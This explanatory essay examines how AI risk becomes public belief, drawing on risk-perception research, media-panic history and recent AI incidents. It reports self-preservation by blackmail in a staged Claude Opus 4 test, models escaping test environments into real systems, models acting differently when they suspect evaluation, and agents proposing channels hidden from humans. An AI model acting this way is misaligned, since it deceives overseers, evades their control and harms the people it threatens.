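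A staged test is useful only if the system behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its makers intend. An honest model might well suspect this, and the suspicion need not change its behaviour. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), reports that Anthropic's own audits, using tools that read the model's internal states, linked suspicion of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The post criticises the company for giving almost no estimate of whether that awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or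 by how much.

A test can understate or overstate the risk. A model that suspects a test of its honesty may behave better than it otherwise would, which would make the risk look smaller. In the four break-ins, the models had reason to think that nothing they attacked was real, which may have made them bolder. Bad behaviour in a test is therefore easier to interpret than good behaviour, because it at least shows what the model is capable of.

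### Anthropic's low-risk rating

Developers have so little data on catastrophic risk that they rate it by argument. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as low. The rating rests on separate claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly and that a severe, hidden and general misalignment is very unlikely. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a model released on 1 September explains that the company raised the rating from "very low" because recent incidents in security tests had increased its uncertainty.

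METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on balance with the low rating. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They judged the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. On that view, the risk could rise as models improve even if precautions stay the same.

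The review is also limited, as audits usually are, by what the audited company hands over. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field lacks settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to score well. If Cotra is right, these benchmarks can't show whether widespread fear of losing control of AI is exaggerated or justified.

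### What the public counts as risk

People may also use "risk" to mean something other than what the instruments measure. The American psychologist Paul Slovic gave the best-known account of this in *Perception of Risk* (1987), drawing on a decade of work with colleagues. Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate how risky hazards such as nuclear power, smoking and X-rays were, and then to rate the same hazards on qualities such as how new the danger is and how much the person exposed can control it. The approach became known as the psychometric paradigm because it used numerical scales.

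The qualities fell into two main groups. One, which Slovic called dread, combined lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences, and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The other, unfamiliarity, covered hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier lay people judged it and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts' ratings followed expected annual deaths much more closely. When 30 activities and technologies were ranked by risk, members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, put nuclear power first, while experts ranked it 20th and motor vehicles first.

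Lay people's estimates of annual deaths were roughly in line with the official figures when the researchers asked for them, but lay people did not judge risk by deaths alone. Slovic concluded that the public's idea of risk was richer than the experts' and included legitimate concerns that expert assessments leave out, such as whether people consented to the danger and whether it might harm future generations.

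AI scores high on both groups of qualities. A robotaxi passenger has no control over an unfamiliar machine, while a driver is in control and doing something familiar. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the association, which represents state road safety offices, objected that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. One answer is that someone could reasonably accept more danger from a car they steer themselves than from one they don't.

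One objection is that the expert group behind the famous ranking had only 15 members. Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, also argued that the strong correlations came from averaging many people's answers about each hazard, and that dread and unfamiliarity explained only about a fifth of the differences between individuals. General temperament may account for some of the rest. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) used a Pew survey to group 5,255 American adults by their worries about AI. The more worried groups also rated ordinary road dangers, such as speeding and drunk driving, as more serious. But when people compared AI driving with human driving, their answers were related more to their trust in AI than to their general level of worry. So lowering people's worry about AI might not change what they think of robotaxis.

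In *The Laws of Fear* (2002), a review of Slovic's work, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepted that people may care about fairness and control as well as deaths. But he argued that many disagreements between the public and experts come from ordinary mistakes, such as judging how likely a danger is by how easily an example comes to mind. Someone may prefer driving because they value control, but that is not a reason to believe that robotaxis crash more often than human drivers.

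A survey could separate fear based on a factual mistake from fear that has other causes. An interviewer would ask people how often they think a Waymo crashes compared with a human driver, and whether they would ride in one, then give them the measured rates and ask the second question again. People who become willing to ride were afraid at least partly because they had the facts wrong. Those who accept the figures and still refuse are weighing something the crash rate leaves out, or don't trust the figures to hold for the next ride. Nobody can yet run the same survey on loss of control over AI, because there is no measured rate to give people.

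## How does an incident or a test result become a public belief?

Few people who worry about AI have read an incident report or a laboratory's test results. They learned of them from a news story, a friend or a post on social media, and everyone who passed the account along chose what to keep. Two theories that grew out of the study of older hazards, such as nuclear power and toxic waste, describe this process.

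### From event to ripple

The *social amplification of risk* is the process by which media, groups and institutions increase or reduce public concern about a hazard. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why hazards that experts rate as minor sometimes cause great alarm and expense. One of their examples was the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which released so little radioactivity that it will probably kill nobody. The accident still led to stricter rules, reduced reactor operation worldwide and strengthened opposition to nuclear power.

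In Kasperson and colleagues' account, the process begins with an event, such as an accident, a leak or a new scientific finding. The "amplification stations", meaning scientists, journalists, campaigners and officials, receive more information than they can use and pass on a fraction of it. They add interpretations and symbols, so the public may get a version that several people have already rewritten. People compare it with what their friends think and decide what the event is a sign of. Institutions respond with an inquiry, a recall or a new rule. Secondary effects, or "ripples", then reach people who had no part in the event. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but worldwide sales of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than 25%.

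It follows that heavy coverage should raise concern, whether or not it is accurate or balanced. Public disputes between experts should raise it too, because they make it seem that nobody understands the hazard. A small accident in an unfamiliar system should alarm people more than a deadly train crash, because they learn nothing new about trains from the crash. The process can also reduce concern, as it did for smoking, radon gas in homes and driving without a seat belt, according to the 1988 article.

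### Why repetition convinces

An *availability cascade* is a loop in which repeating a claim makes it easier to recall, so more people believe and repeat it. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, give two reasons the loop continues. Some people lack information of their own and reasonably treat other people's belief as evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet, or exaggerate their concern, because they don't want to look callous.

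They imagine a resident of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump, who thinks her neighbours are overreacting. At first she finds other sceptics to talk to. As the alarm grows, she meets fewer of them, reads fewer cautious articles, and begins to wonder what she has missed. Once she voices alarm herself, the remaining sceptics have one fewer ally.

Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs". In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, estimated that Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, would give cancer to about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of an apple with a skull and crossbones. Demand for apples had already collapsed by the time the US Environmental Protection Agency put the risk at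 one in 111,000, a figure it later cut to one in 250,000. That is about a sixtieth of the campaigners' estimate. (A footnote in the article mentions two scientists who still thought the alarm rested on solid evidence.)

Kuran and Sunstein thought such campaigns could sometimes do good by drawing attention to a real problem that the public had neglected for years. A wave of alarm is also not a cascade unless people's fear depends on other people's. If millions of people see the same plane crash on the news and each becomes afraid independently, that is not a cascade. The theory predicts that during a cascade people will voice more alarm in public than they feel in private, and that those with good information of their own will be hardest to sway.

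### How well the theories have done in tests

The evidence is strongest for retelling. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) gave the first person in each of 15 chains media articles on the benefits and harms of triclosan, a disputed antibacterial agent. That person described it in conversation to a second, who described it to a third, and so on for up to ten people. In a typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the next conversation and three reached the end, all three distorted. Later speakers added seven that the first had not mentioned.

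The facts decayed, but the sense of danger survived better. Negative statements outlasted positive ones, and people who thought triclosan risky tended to drop the reassuring parts. Moussaïd and colleagues described a listener's change of mind with a formula:

α = α₀ + s(σ − α₀)

Here α₀ is how risky the listener thought the chemical was before hearing the message, from 0 to 1, and α is the same rating afterwards. The message is summarised by σ, the share of negative statements among those that took a side, and s is the listener's openness to influence, about 0.45 in the experiment. Someone who starts at 0.65 and hears a message that is 80% negative moves to 0.65 + 0.45 × 0.15, or about 0.72, and then passes on a version that leans a little further the same way.

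In computer simulations of this process, groups mostly ended up with a more extreme version of their initial beliefs, even when the original message was neutral. The model therefore predicts that talk won't always increase fear, because a worried public will drop the reassurance from a message but a complacent one will drop the warning. Since most Americans are already more uneasy than excited about AI, the model suggests that they will drop the reassurance.

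It may not help much that real readers, unlike people in the middle of a chain, can look up the original. Jagiello and Hills (2018) ran similar chains and found that showing people the original information again did not reduce the bias.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* summarises a study of genetically modified food by Frewer, Miles and Marsh. It found that people saw more risk and less benefit in the food as media coverage increased. Perceived risk fell when coverage declined, but perceived benefits stayed low for at least a year. This link alone doesn't show that coverage causes worry, because editors and readers may both be reacting to the same alarming facts.

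The later stages are harder to test. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, call the 1988 scheme a framework, not a theory, and report the criticism that researchers can use it only after the fact. Under the framework, society amplified the risk if alarm follows an event and attenuated it if none does, so neither outcome could prove the framework wrong. Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, analysed 271,854 American news articles and found that coverage of COVID-19 crowded out other news about risk, which suggests that hazards compete for attention. They also note that researchers lack clear criteria for deciding whether amplification has happened, and that few have studied how it leads to ripple effects. The theory of availability cascades has a similar problem. Much of the evidence consists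 of case histories that the people who proposed it chose to illustrate it, and later work such as Sun (2013), in *Disaster Mythology and Availability Cascades*, applies the idea to new cases without testing it.

### Four stories about AI

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook described chatbots they had trained to haggle over books, hats and balls. When two bots practised against each other, their English turned into repetitive strings, because the training rewarded good deals but not good grammar. The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they changed the set-up to keep the language close to English. In late July news outlets ran headlines saying that Facebook had shut down an AI after it invented its own language, and some added that the engineers had panicked. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and pointed out that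 changing an experiment's settings is not the same as shutting down an AI. The bots did drift away from English, but the panic was added in the retelling, like the seven extra items in the triclosan chain.

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London that, in a simulation, a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites had killed its human operator after the operator called off a strike. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, put the remarks in its online summary under a heading that asked whether Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films, was already here. The story spread worldwide at the start of June. The Air Force denied having run any such simulation, and Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment. He added that the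 outcome was plausible and that nobody needed to run the experiment to see why. Journalists had reported Hamilton's words accurately, so the usual advice to check what the speaker said would not have caught the error. They needed to ask the Air Force whether the test had happened.

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that in a fictional test scenario its new model, Claude Opus 4, often threatened to reveal a damaging secret about the engineer who was about to replace it. In one version it did so in 84% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately built the scenario to leave the model little choice except blackmail or accepting replacement, and reported that the model preferred ethical means when it had them. Many headlines said only that the model blackmailed engineers who tried to take it offline, so a reader could easily conclude that it had threatened real people. Most articles mentioned further down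 that the test was staged, so there was little to correct, but people who read only the headline missed the conditions, which determine what the result means. In June Anthropic published tests in which models from other developers behaved in much the same way, and said that it had seen no such behaviour in real use. The result could also mislead people who dismissed it because the test was staged, since it showed that the model was capable of blackmail.

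The Moltbook incident was partly staged by people. The site opened in January 2026 as a forum where AI agents could post and people could only watch. Within days, screenshots circulated of agents proposing private channels that humans could not read, and well-known technologists shared them as a sign that machines were organising themselves. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that itself warns of AI catastrophe, investigated three of the most widely shared screenshots. He traced two to the accounts of people marketing AI messaging apps, and found that the post in the third did not exist. The security company Wiz then found that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site could not check whether an AI or a person was posting. Wiz also found an unprotected database that would have let an outsider take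 over any agent on the site. This flaw was a better-documented danger than the plotting. Some agents may well have written conspiratorial posts unprompted, since their training data contains many stories about scheming robots, but the screenshots were not reliable evidence of this.

In the Facebook, drone and Moltbook cases, someone with direct knowledge corrected the story within days. Nobody seems to have measured how many people saw the corrections or still believe the first versions, so any estimate of how much these stories harmed public understanding is a guess. Kasperson and colleagues doubted that reassurance can undo a frightening message, and cited the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

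### Television and worry about election fakes

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that warnings took up a much larger share of AI news coverage after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It also reports that journalists referred more often to "AI risks" without specifying any.

The best evidence on whether such news affects beliefs about misbehaviour is about elections. *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* (Yan, Morrow and colleagues, 2025) reports an August 2023 survey of 1,000 American adults about the coming presidential election. Of those surveyed, 44.6% were very concerned and 38.8% somewhat concerned that people could use AI to spread misinformation. Five months later, voters in New Hampshire received calls in an AI imitation of President Biden's voice.

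Using AI tools made no detectable difference to worry, but following news about AI did. Of seven sources of that news, only television had a statistically significant link to worry. People who got AI news from television had 1.47 times the odds of being worried. Because worry was already so common, this means roughly 86% of them were worried, compared with 81% of everyone else. Given the margin of error, the true gap could be anywhere from under one percentage point to as much as ten.

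The finding about television is weak. The estimate for print was almost as large as television's, and probably missed significance because fewer people relied on print. Testing seven sources at the usual 5% threshold also gives about a 30% chance that at least one will look significant by luck (1 − 0.95⁷, if the tests are independent). The link was strongest among people over 65, so age may explain part of it. The general link between worry and how often people follow AI news is firmer, but the study is correlational. News may make people worry, worried people may seek out news, or an interest in politics may cause both. The study used quota sampling, not random selection, and Yan and colleagues did not examine what the television reports said.

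Only about a third of the sample had used a tool like ChatGPT, and those people worried about as much as the rest, which is evidence against the idea that personal experience of AI drove the worry. This fits both theories, in which people learn about a hazard mostly from others.

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity this decade, and that neither company was acting responsibly. The announcement had over 150 million views within two days (Fortune, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, publicly agreed that developers believe this, and Reuters reported that he put the chance of such a catastrophe within a decade at more than 10%.

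In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why this warning spread when so many similar ones had not. The 1988 article offers part of an answer. It lists officials resigning "in conscience" among the events likely to send a strong signal, since this suggests to the public that the managers are concealing the risks. But when Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 with a public complaint about safety, the reaction was far smaller. Part of the difference by 2026 was the news. PBS reported that over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, so Coxon's audience had a recent example in mind. Still, nobody can tell from a single case how much of the reaction was due to the incidents, and how much to his wording or luck with X's algorithm.

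The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that Coxon, the researcher, had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake. The OECD's incident monitor also recorded the resignation, as *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), so anyone who counts the monitor's entries as harms will include a warning about harm.

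A run of alarming polls came next. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a Politico poll in which about two-thirds of adults saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Respondents estimated a probability, not how afraid they were, and the poll as described had no earlier reading for comparison, so it supports neither "terrified" nor "now". Pollsters also ask more questions about a subject when it is in the news, so a cluster of worrying results may show that pollsters became more interested, even if the public's views had not changed since July.

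Only questions repeated with the same wording can show a change in public belief. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share who thought AI was harming society reached its highest level since the series began in March, but the rise from August was within the margin of error. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm and good barely changed from March, and the share of Gallup's respondents who named technology as the country's top problem stayed as low as before. The clearest change was in Anthropic's survey, where the share of the public expecting a Nobel-level discovery from AI by 2030 rose. That is a belief about what AI will be able to do, and people who hold it may be hopeful or fearful.

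The repeated questions thus show a small rise in fear at most, whereas a simple version of either theory would predict a jump after so much dramatic coverage. Perhaps opinion was already so negative that few people were left to convert. Or the episode may have changed what people paid attention to more than what they thought. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Even a clear rise would not have been due to Coxon alone, because on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading American companies to slow down together. Nor would it have proved a cascade, because millions of people who read the same post may each have drawn their own conclusion.

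### Who gains from fear?

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that compared advanced AI to a "real and mysterious creature" and defended being afraid of it. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they govern. Sacks argued that frightened legislators pass laws that a rich laboratory can afford to obey and a start-up can't, and he blamed Anthropic for a rush of state bills. Clark called the accusation perplexing. A week later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's record, including its support for a Californian safety law that exempted developers with annual revenue under $500 million.

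The exemption is a good answer to the claim about start-ups, at least for that law, but not to the broader charge that warnings about a product's dangers also advertise its power. In the Politico poll, 26% of Americans thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. Campaigners can also gain donations and influence from fear, and publishers gain readers. The Alar campaigners planned to repeat their message through so many outlets that ordinary consumers could not avoid it.

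But frightening the public is a risky way to sell anything. Warnings invite regulation, and in the same poll 48% wanted to pause AI development outright, which would hurt Anthropic as much as its rivals. The charge also fits Coxon's case badly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before his shares in the company would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He did gain a very large audience, but leaving when he did makes a financial motive less likely.

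Motives are also mixed. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledged that availability entrepreneurs may act from selfishness, altruism or both, and a company can sincerely believe a warning that happens to help it. Companies that play down risks have an interest too, as do investors who would lose money if development slowed. Claims from interested parties deserve more checking, but the checking has to test the claim rather than the motive. Other researchers can check the blackmail test by running similar scenarios, and the summer's break-ins can be checked against records of what the models did.

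The charge of fearmongering could affect what the public learns. Anthropic designed the blackmail test, ran it on its own model and published the result in May 2025, when no law required it to. If disclosures like this mainly bring a company accusations of fearmongering, its rivals have a reason to test less or to keep their results private.

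## What does the history of media panics show?

People who play down fears about AI often point out that earlier generations feared novels, radio and comic books. Socrates complained that writing would ruin learners' memories. This history is a reason to wait for the fear of AI to pass only if the older alarms were as groundless as people now remember and AI is much like the things that set them off. Both assumptions may be wrong.

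### What counts as a moral panic

A *moral panic* is a surge of public alarm over a supposed threat, out of proportion to the evidence for it. *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (Cohen, 1972) made the term famous with a study of the Mods and Rockers, two groups of teenagers who scuffled and broke things at English seaside resorts in 1964. Newspapers wrote of terror and wrecked towns, but the damage at Clacton, where the trouble began, came to about £513.

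In 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda gave five criteria for recognising a moral panic. People are concerned about a threat and hostile to whoever seems responsible, the "folk devils" of Cohen's title. There is a consensus, at least among influential people and the media, that the threat is serious. The reaction is disproportionate to the harm. The episode is also volatile, flaring up and dying down quickly.

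A moral panic can start from a real event. In February 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger, near Liverpool. Such killings were extremely rare and not becoming more common, but newspapers treated this one as a sign of what had gone wrong with Britain. After the trial judge said he suspected violent videos might be part of the explanation, a story spread that one boy's father had rented the horror film *Child's Play 3*. *The Sun* burned horror videos in public, and Scotland's largest video chain burned its copies of the film. Cohen reports that four months later a senior police officer said checks of the boys' homes and the rental records had turned up neither that film nor anything like it. Parliament still tightened the rules on classifying videos in 1994.

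### Why each new medium starts the argument again

In 1941 an American paediatrician, Mary Preston, reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. She compared their habit to an alcoholic's drinking. Researchers have since asked much the same question about comics, television, video games and social media. The psychologist Orben (2020) tried to explain in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* why researchers start from scratch each time.

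Her cycle has four stages. In the first, a medium becomes popular, especially with children, and people assume that it is changing society by itself and that nobody can steer it. They connect it with something that already worries them, such as youth crime. In the second, politicians take up the cause because it is an easy way to look like defenders of children, and they ask scientists for answers. In the third, scientists study the new medium almost as if no earlier one had existed. In the fourth, the evidence arrives too slowly to guide policy, another technology appears, and people start worrying about that instead.

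The research restarts with each new medium because the field grew up around a practical worry and has no shared theory of how media affect people. Such a theory would let researchers treat each new medium as a test of what they already knew. Instead, they begin by treating the medium and its audience as uniform, and ask whether television makes children violent. Later they ask which children, watching which programmes, and whether aggressive children simply prefer violent ones. Researchers had reached some of these better questions about film in 1933 and about radio in 1941. But when the public starts to worry about something new, grants and headlines shift to it, and researchers return to the crude first question.

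Orben suggests that investigating comics in 1954 helped Senator Estes Kefauver to run for president, but he had already run in 1952, after televised hearings on organised crime made him famous. Her account of research lagging behind new technology is stronger, and studies of AI have a similar problem, since companies often replace a model soon after someone has tested it.

Orben worries that slow research will miss a harmful new technology until it is too embedded in daily life to change. She suggests studying particular uses instead of whole technologies, always reporting how large an effect is, and letting policymakers act early, provided they monitor the results and correct their mistakes.

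### The Martian broadcast

On 30 October 1938 the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, much of it written as news bulletins about Martians landing in New Jersey. The next day's newspapers reported a mass panic. In 1940 the psychologist Hadley Cantril gave those reports scientific backing, estimating that at least six million people had heard the programme and at least a million of them had been frightened.

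The evidence for those numbers is poor. Cantril's estimate of the audience relied on a poll taken about six weeks later, when some people may have claimed to have heard a programme they had only read about. His researchers also interviewed 135 people in depth, but picked more than 100 of them because the broadcast was known to have upset them. Such interviews can show why some listeners believed in the Martians, but not how many did. On the night of the broadcast, a ratings company telephoned 5,000 households, and only 2% said they were listening to Welles. That would be about 2.6 million Americans, under half of Cantril's figure, although the callers would have missed anyone who tuned in afterwards.

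The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow pointed to the 2% figure in 2013 and called the panic a myth. They argued that newspapers had a reason to exaggerate it, because radio was taking their advertising. Another historian, A. Brad Schwartz, read hundreds of letters that listeners had sent to Welles and to the broadcasting regulator, and found that some had been terrified but few had fled.

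The alarm over the 1938 *War of the Worlds* broadcast had few immediate consequences. CBS promised not to use fake bulletins in dramas where they could cause immediate alarm, and the regulator let the matter rest. The broadcast had a larger effect on what people believed about audiences. For decades, textbooks used it as proof that a convincing fake could cause mass panic across a country, and anyone who expects AI fakes to do the same may be relying on a panic that mostly didn't happen.

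### Comic books

By the early 1950s most American children read comics, and some were gruesome. Fredric Wertham, a psychiatrist who ran a low-cost clinic in Harlem, argued in *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954) that comics contributed to children's delinquency. The sociologist C. Wright Mills praised the book in the *New York Times*. At Senate subcommittee hearings that spring, the publisher William Gaines said that a cover showing a woman's severed head was in good taste for a horror comic.

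In October 1954 the publishers adopted the Comics Code to head off regulation. It banned vampires, werewolves and the walking dead, and required good to triumph over evil. The Code was voluntary, but many distributors refused comics that lacked its seal. Gaines's company soon gave up its horror and crime titles, and many artists and writers left the trade, though television was also taking readers away. The last big publishers dropped the Code in 2011. Britain went further than the United States and in 1955 made it a crime to sell horror comics to children.

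Wertham's papers became available to researchers in 2010. Carol Tilley, a historian of libraries and children's reading, compared them with the book and found in 2012 that he had altered and exaggerated his evidence. He had merged some patients into one and left out facts that pointed to other causes. In the book, for example, 13-year-old Dorothy plays truant and admires the violent heroine of a jungle comic. In his notes, she was also a runaway and a gang member.

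Tilley's discovery removes Wertham's evidence that comics did harm, but it doesn't show that they were harmless, because nobody had run a study that could have settled the question. By the time anyone checked his evidence, publishers had accepted restrictions for more than half a century.

### Video games

American senators held hearings on violent video games in 1993, and the industry responded the next year with age ratings, which it still uses. Alarm grew after the school shooting at Columbine, Colorado, in 1999, because the killers had played the shooting game *Doom*. In 2005 California banned the sale of violent games to children.

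Researchers disagreed about how strongly violent video games were linked to aggression. In 2010, Craig Anderson and colleagues pooled studies covering about 130,000 people and found a correlation of roughly 0.19 between playing violent games and aggressive behaviour. In 2015, Christopher Ferguson pooled 101 studies of children and teenagers and found a correlation of about 0.06. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in aggressive behaviour that playing violent games accounts for, which is about 3.6% in the first analysis and 0.4% in the second. Other researchers found signs that journals had published experiments that found an effect more readily than those that didn't, which would inflate the pooled figure.

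The definition of aggression matters too. Many experiments measured it by how loud a blast of noise a player chose to inflict on an opponent, while surveys often measured it by fights or arguments. Neither is much like a school shooting, which is too rare to study with these methods. In 2018, a review of 24 studies that followed young people over time found that those who played violent games became slightly more physically aggressive. In 2019, a British study of about 1,000 teenagers, with an analysis plan published in advance, found no link. A small effect on everyday aggression remains possible, but the evidence for an effect on serious violence is very weak.

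The US Supreme Court struck down California's law on free-speech grounds in 2011. The majority also noted that the studies showed correlation rather than cause, and that the effects were small and no different from those of other media. The state had to pay much of the industry's legal costs. This alarm had the most useful result of the three, because parents can use the ratings to see what is in a game, whether or not violent games make anyone violent.

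### How much fear is too much?

Calling a reaction disproportionate requires knowing how large the threat was. In 1978, Stuart Hall and colleagues described British alarm about mugging as a moral panic. Waddington (1986), in *Mugging as a moral panic*, objected that such robberies were increasing at the time and asked what a proportionate response would have been. Without an answer, "moral panic" may mean only that the sociologist does not share the public's worry.

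Cohen replied, in his introduction to the book's 2002 edition, that in many cases anyone can check whether an alarm is out of proportion. If about 200 false asylum applications succeeded each year, for example, it would be an exaggeration to say that bogus refugees were flooding the country, whatever one thinks about immigration. But he conceded that numbers can't measure what an event means to people, and that sociologists' political sympathies had influenced which alarms they chose to expose.

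Goode (2008), in *moral panics and disproportionality*, answered critics who said that nobody can measure whether a fear is out of proportion to the threat, but also that fear of LSD in the 1960s was a rational response to a real danger. He pointed out that if fear and threat can't be compared, nobody can call the fear rational either. He compared one hazard with another instead. Alcohol harms unborn children and makes some drinkers feel invincible, but in the 1960s it caused far less outcry than LSD did.

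Goode also listed signs of a panic, such as false horror stories, rare outcomes presented as typical, and words like "epidemic" and "plague". In 1967 *Science* published a report that LSD damaged chromosomes, and the press spread it widely. A detailed refutation four years later got far less attention. These signs are useful for spotting bad reporting, but they don't show how big a threat is, because people also use frightening words in real emergencies.

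### Alarms that turned out to be right

Lists of past panics leave out alarms that people later came to see as justified. They include novels and jazz because we came to accept them, but not cigarettes or asbestos, because we now remember the alarms about those as warnings. Counting the panics on such a list therefore can't show how often alarms are false.

A better test would start from alarms in general and check how each turned out. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner in a 2013 European Environment Agency report, comes close to this for health and the environment. It takes 88 cases that critics of regulation and others had called false alarms and compares each with scientific reviews. An alarm counted as false only if it had led to regulation and scientists were at least fairly confident that the suspected risk did not exist.

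| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Asbestos in schools |
| The evidence was still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Authorities never regulated | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The problem was a trade-off between risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

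The other three false alarms were about the expected return of a maize disease, the safety of irradiated food, and swine flu in 1976. The American government planned to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu, and reached 40 million people before it became clear that no epidemic was coming. The programme caused some deaths, which shows that false alarms can be harmful. Hansen and Tickner accept that officials could hardly have known at the time that this alarm was false.

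The result is striking because someone had already picked out these alarms as mistaken. Kuran and Sunstein used Love Canal and Alar, two of the most famous examples of public overreaction, to illustrate how fear can reinforce itself, but this list counts Love Canal as a real risk and Alar as a trade-off.

But the definitions keep the number of false alarms low. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism led parents in Britain to refuse the vaccine, but it is not among the four because no government restricted the vaccine. If all 11 unregulated alarms had been false, there would be 15 false alarms and 28 real risks, so false alarms would make up about a third of the cases with a verdict. That is too high, because at least one of the 11, the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device, did injure women. Without the unregulated alarms, the share is 4 in 32, or one in eight. Some of the 32 uncertain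 cases are probably false alarms too, because it is harder to show that something is harmless than that it is harmful.

Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Their chapter also appeared in a report that argues for acting early on warnings. None of the 88 cases is about the content of a medium, so the review doesn't measure how often people are wrong about comics or games. It does show that alarms about new products and technologies in general are not mostly false.

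### Teenagers and social media

Researchers still disagree about whether alarm over social media is unfounded, as it was over comics, or justified, as it was over cigarettes. The American psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for much of the rise in teenage depression. Sceptics such as Orben have found only weak links between screen use and well-being.

Recent studies have not settled whether social media harms children's mental health. In 2025 Jason Nagata and colleagues followed nearly 12,000 American children for three years from the age of nine or ten. When children used social media more than was usual for them, they tended to have more depressive symptoms a year later, but more symptoms did not predict more use. This is some evidence that the social media use comes first, though something else, such as trouble at school, might have caused both. A University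 of Manchester study of about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14, reported in January 2026, found no sign that more time on social media led to more anxiety or depression the next year.

The children differed in age and the researchers used different measures, so both results may be right. Both teams also measured time, so an hour of messaging friends counted the same as an hour of being blackmailed by a stranger.

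Teenagers worry more about social media's effect on their peers than on themselves. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 48% said social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age, but only 14% said this about themselves.

Australia acted without waiting for agreement, and since 10 December 2025 it has required the main social media platforms to keep out children under 16. By mid-January the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The ban may produce better evidence than the studies so far, because it applied to a whole country at once and researchers can compare Australian children with those elsewhere. If Australian children's mental health doesn't improve, supporters can still say that too many of them got round the ban.

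### Is the alarm about AI another panic?

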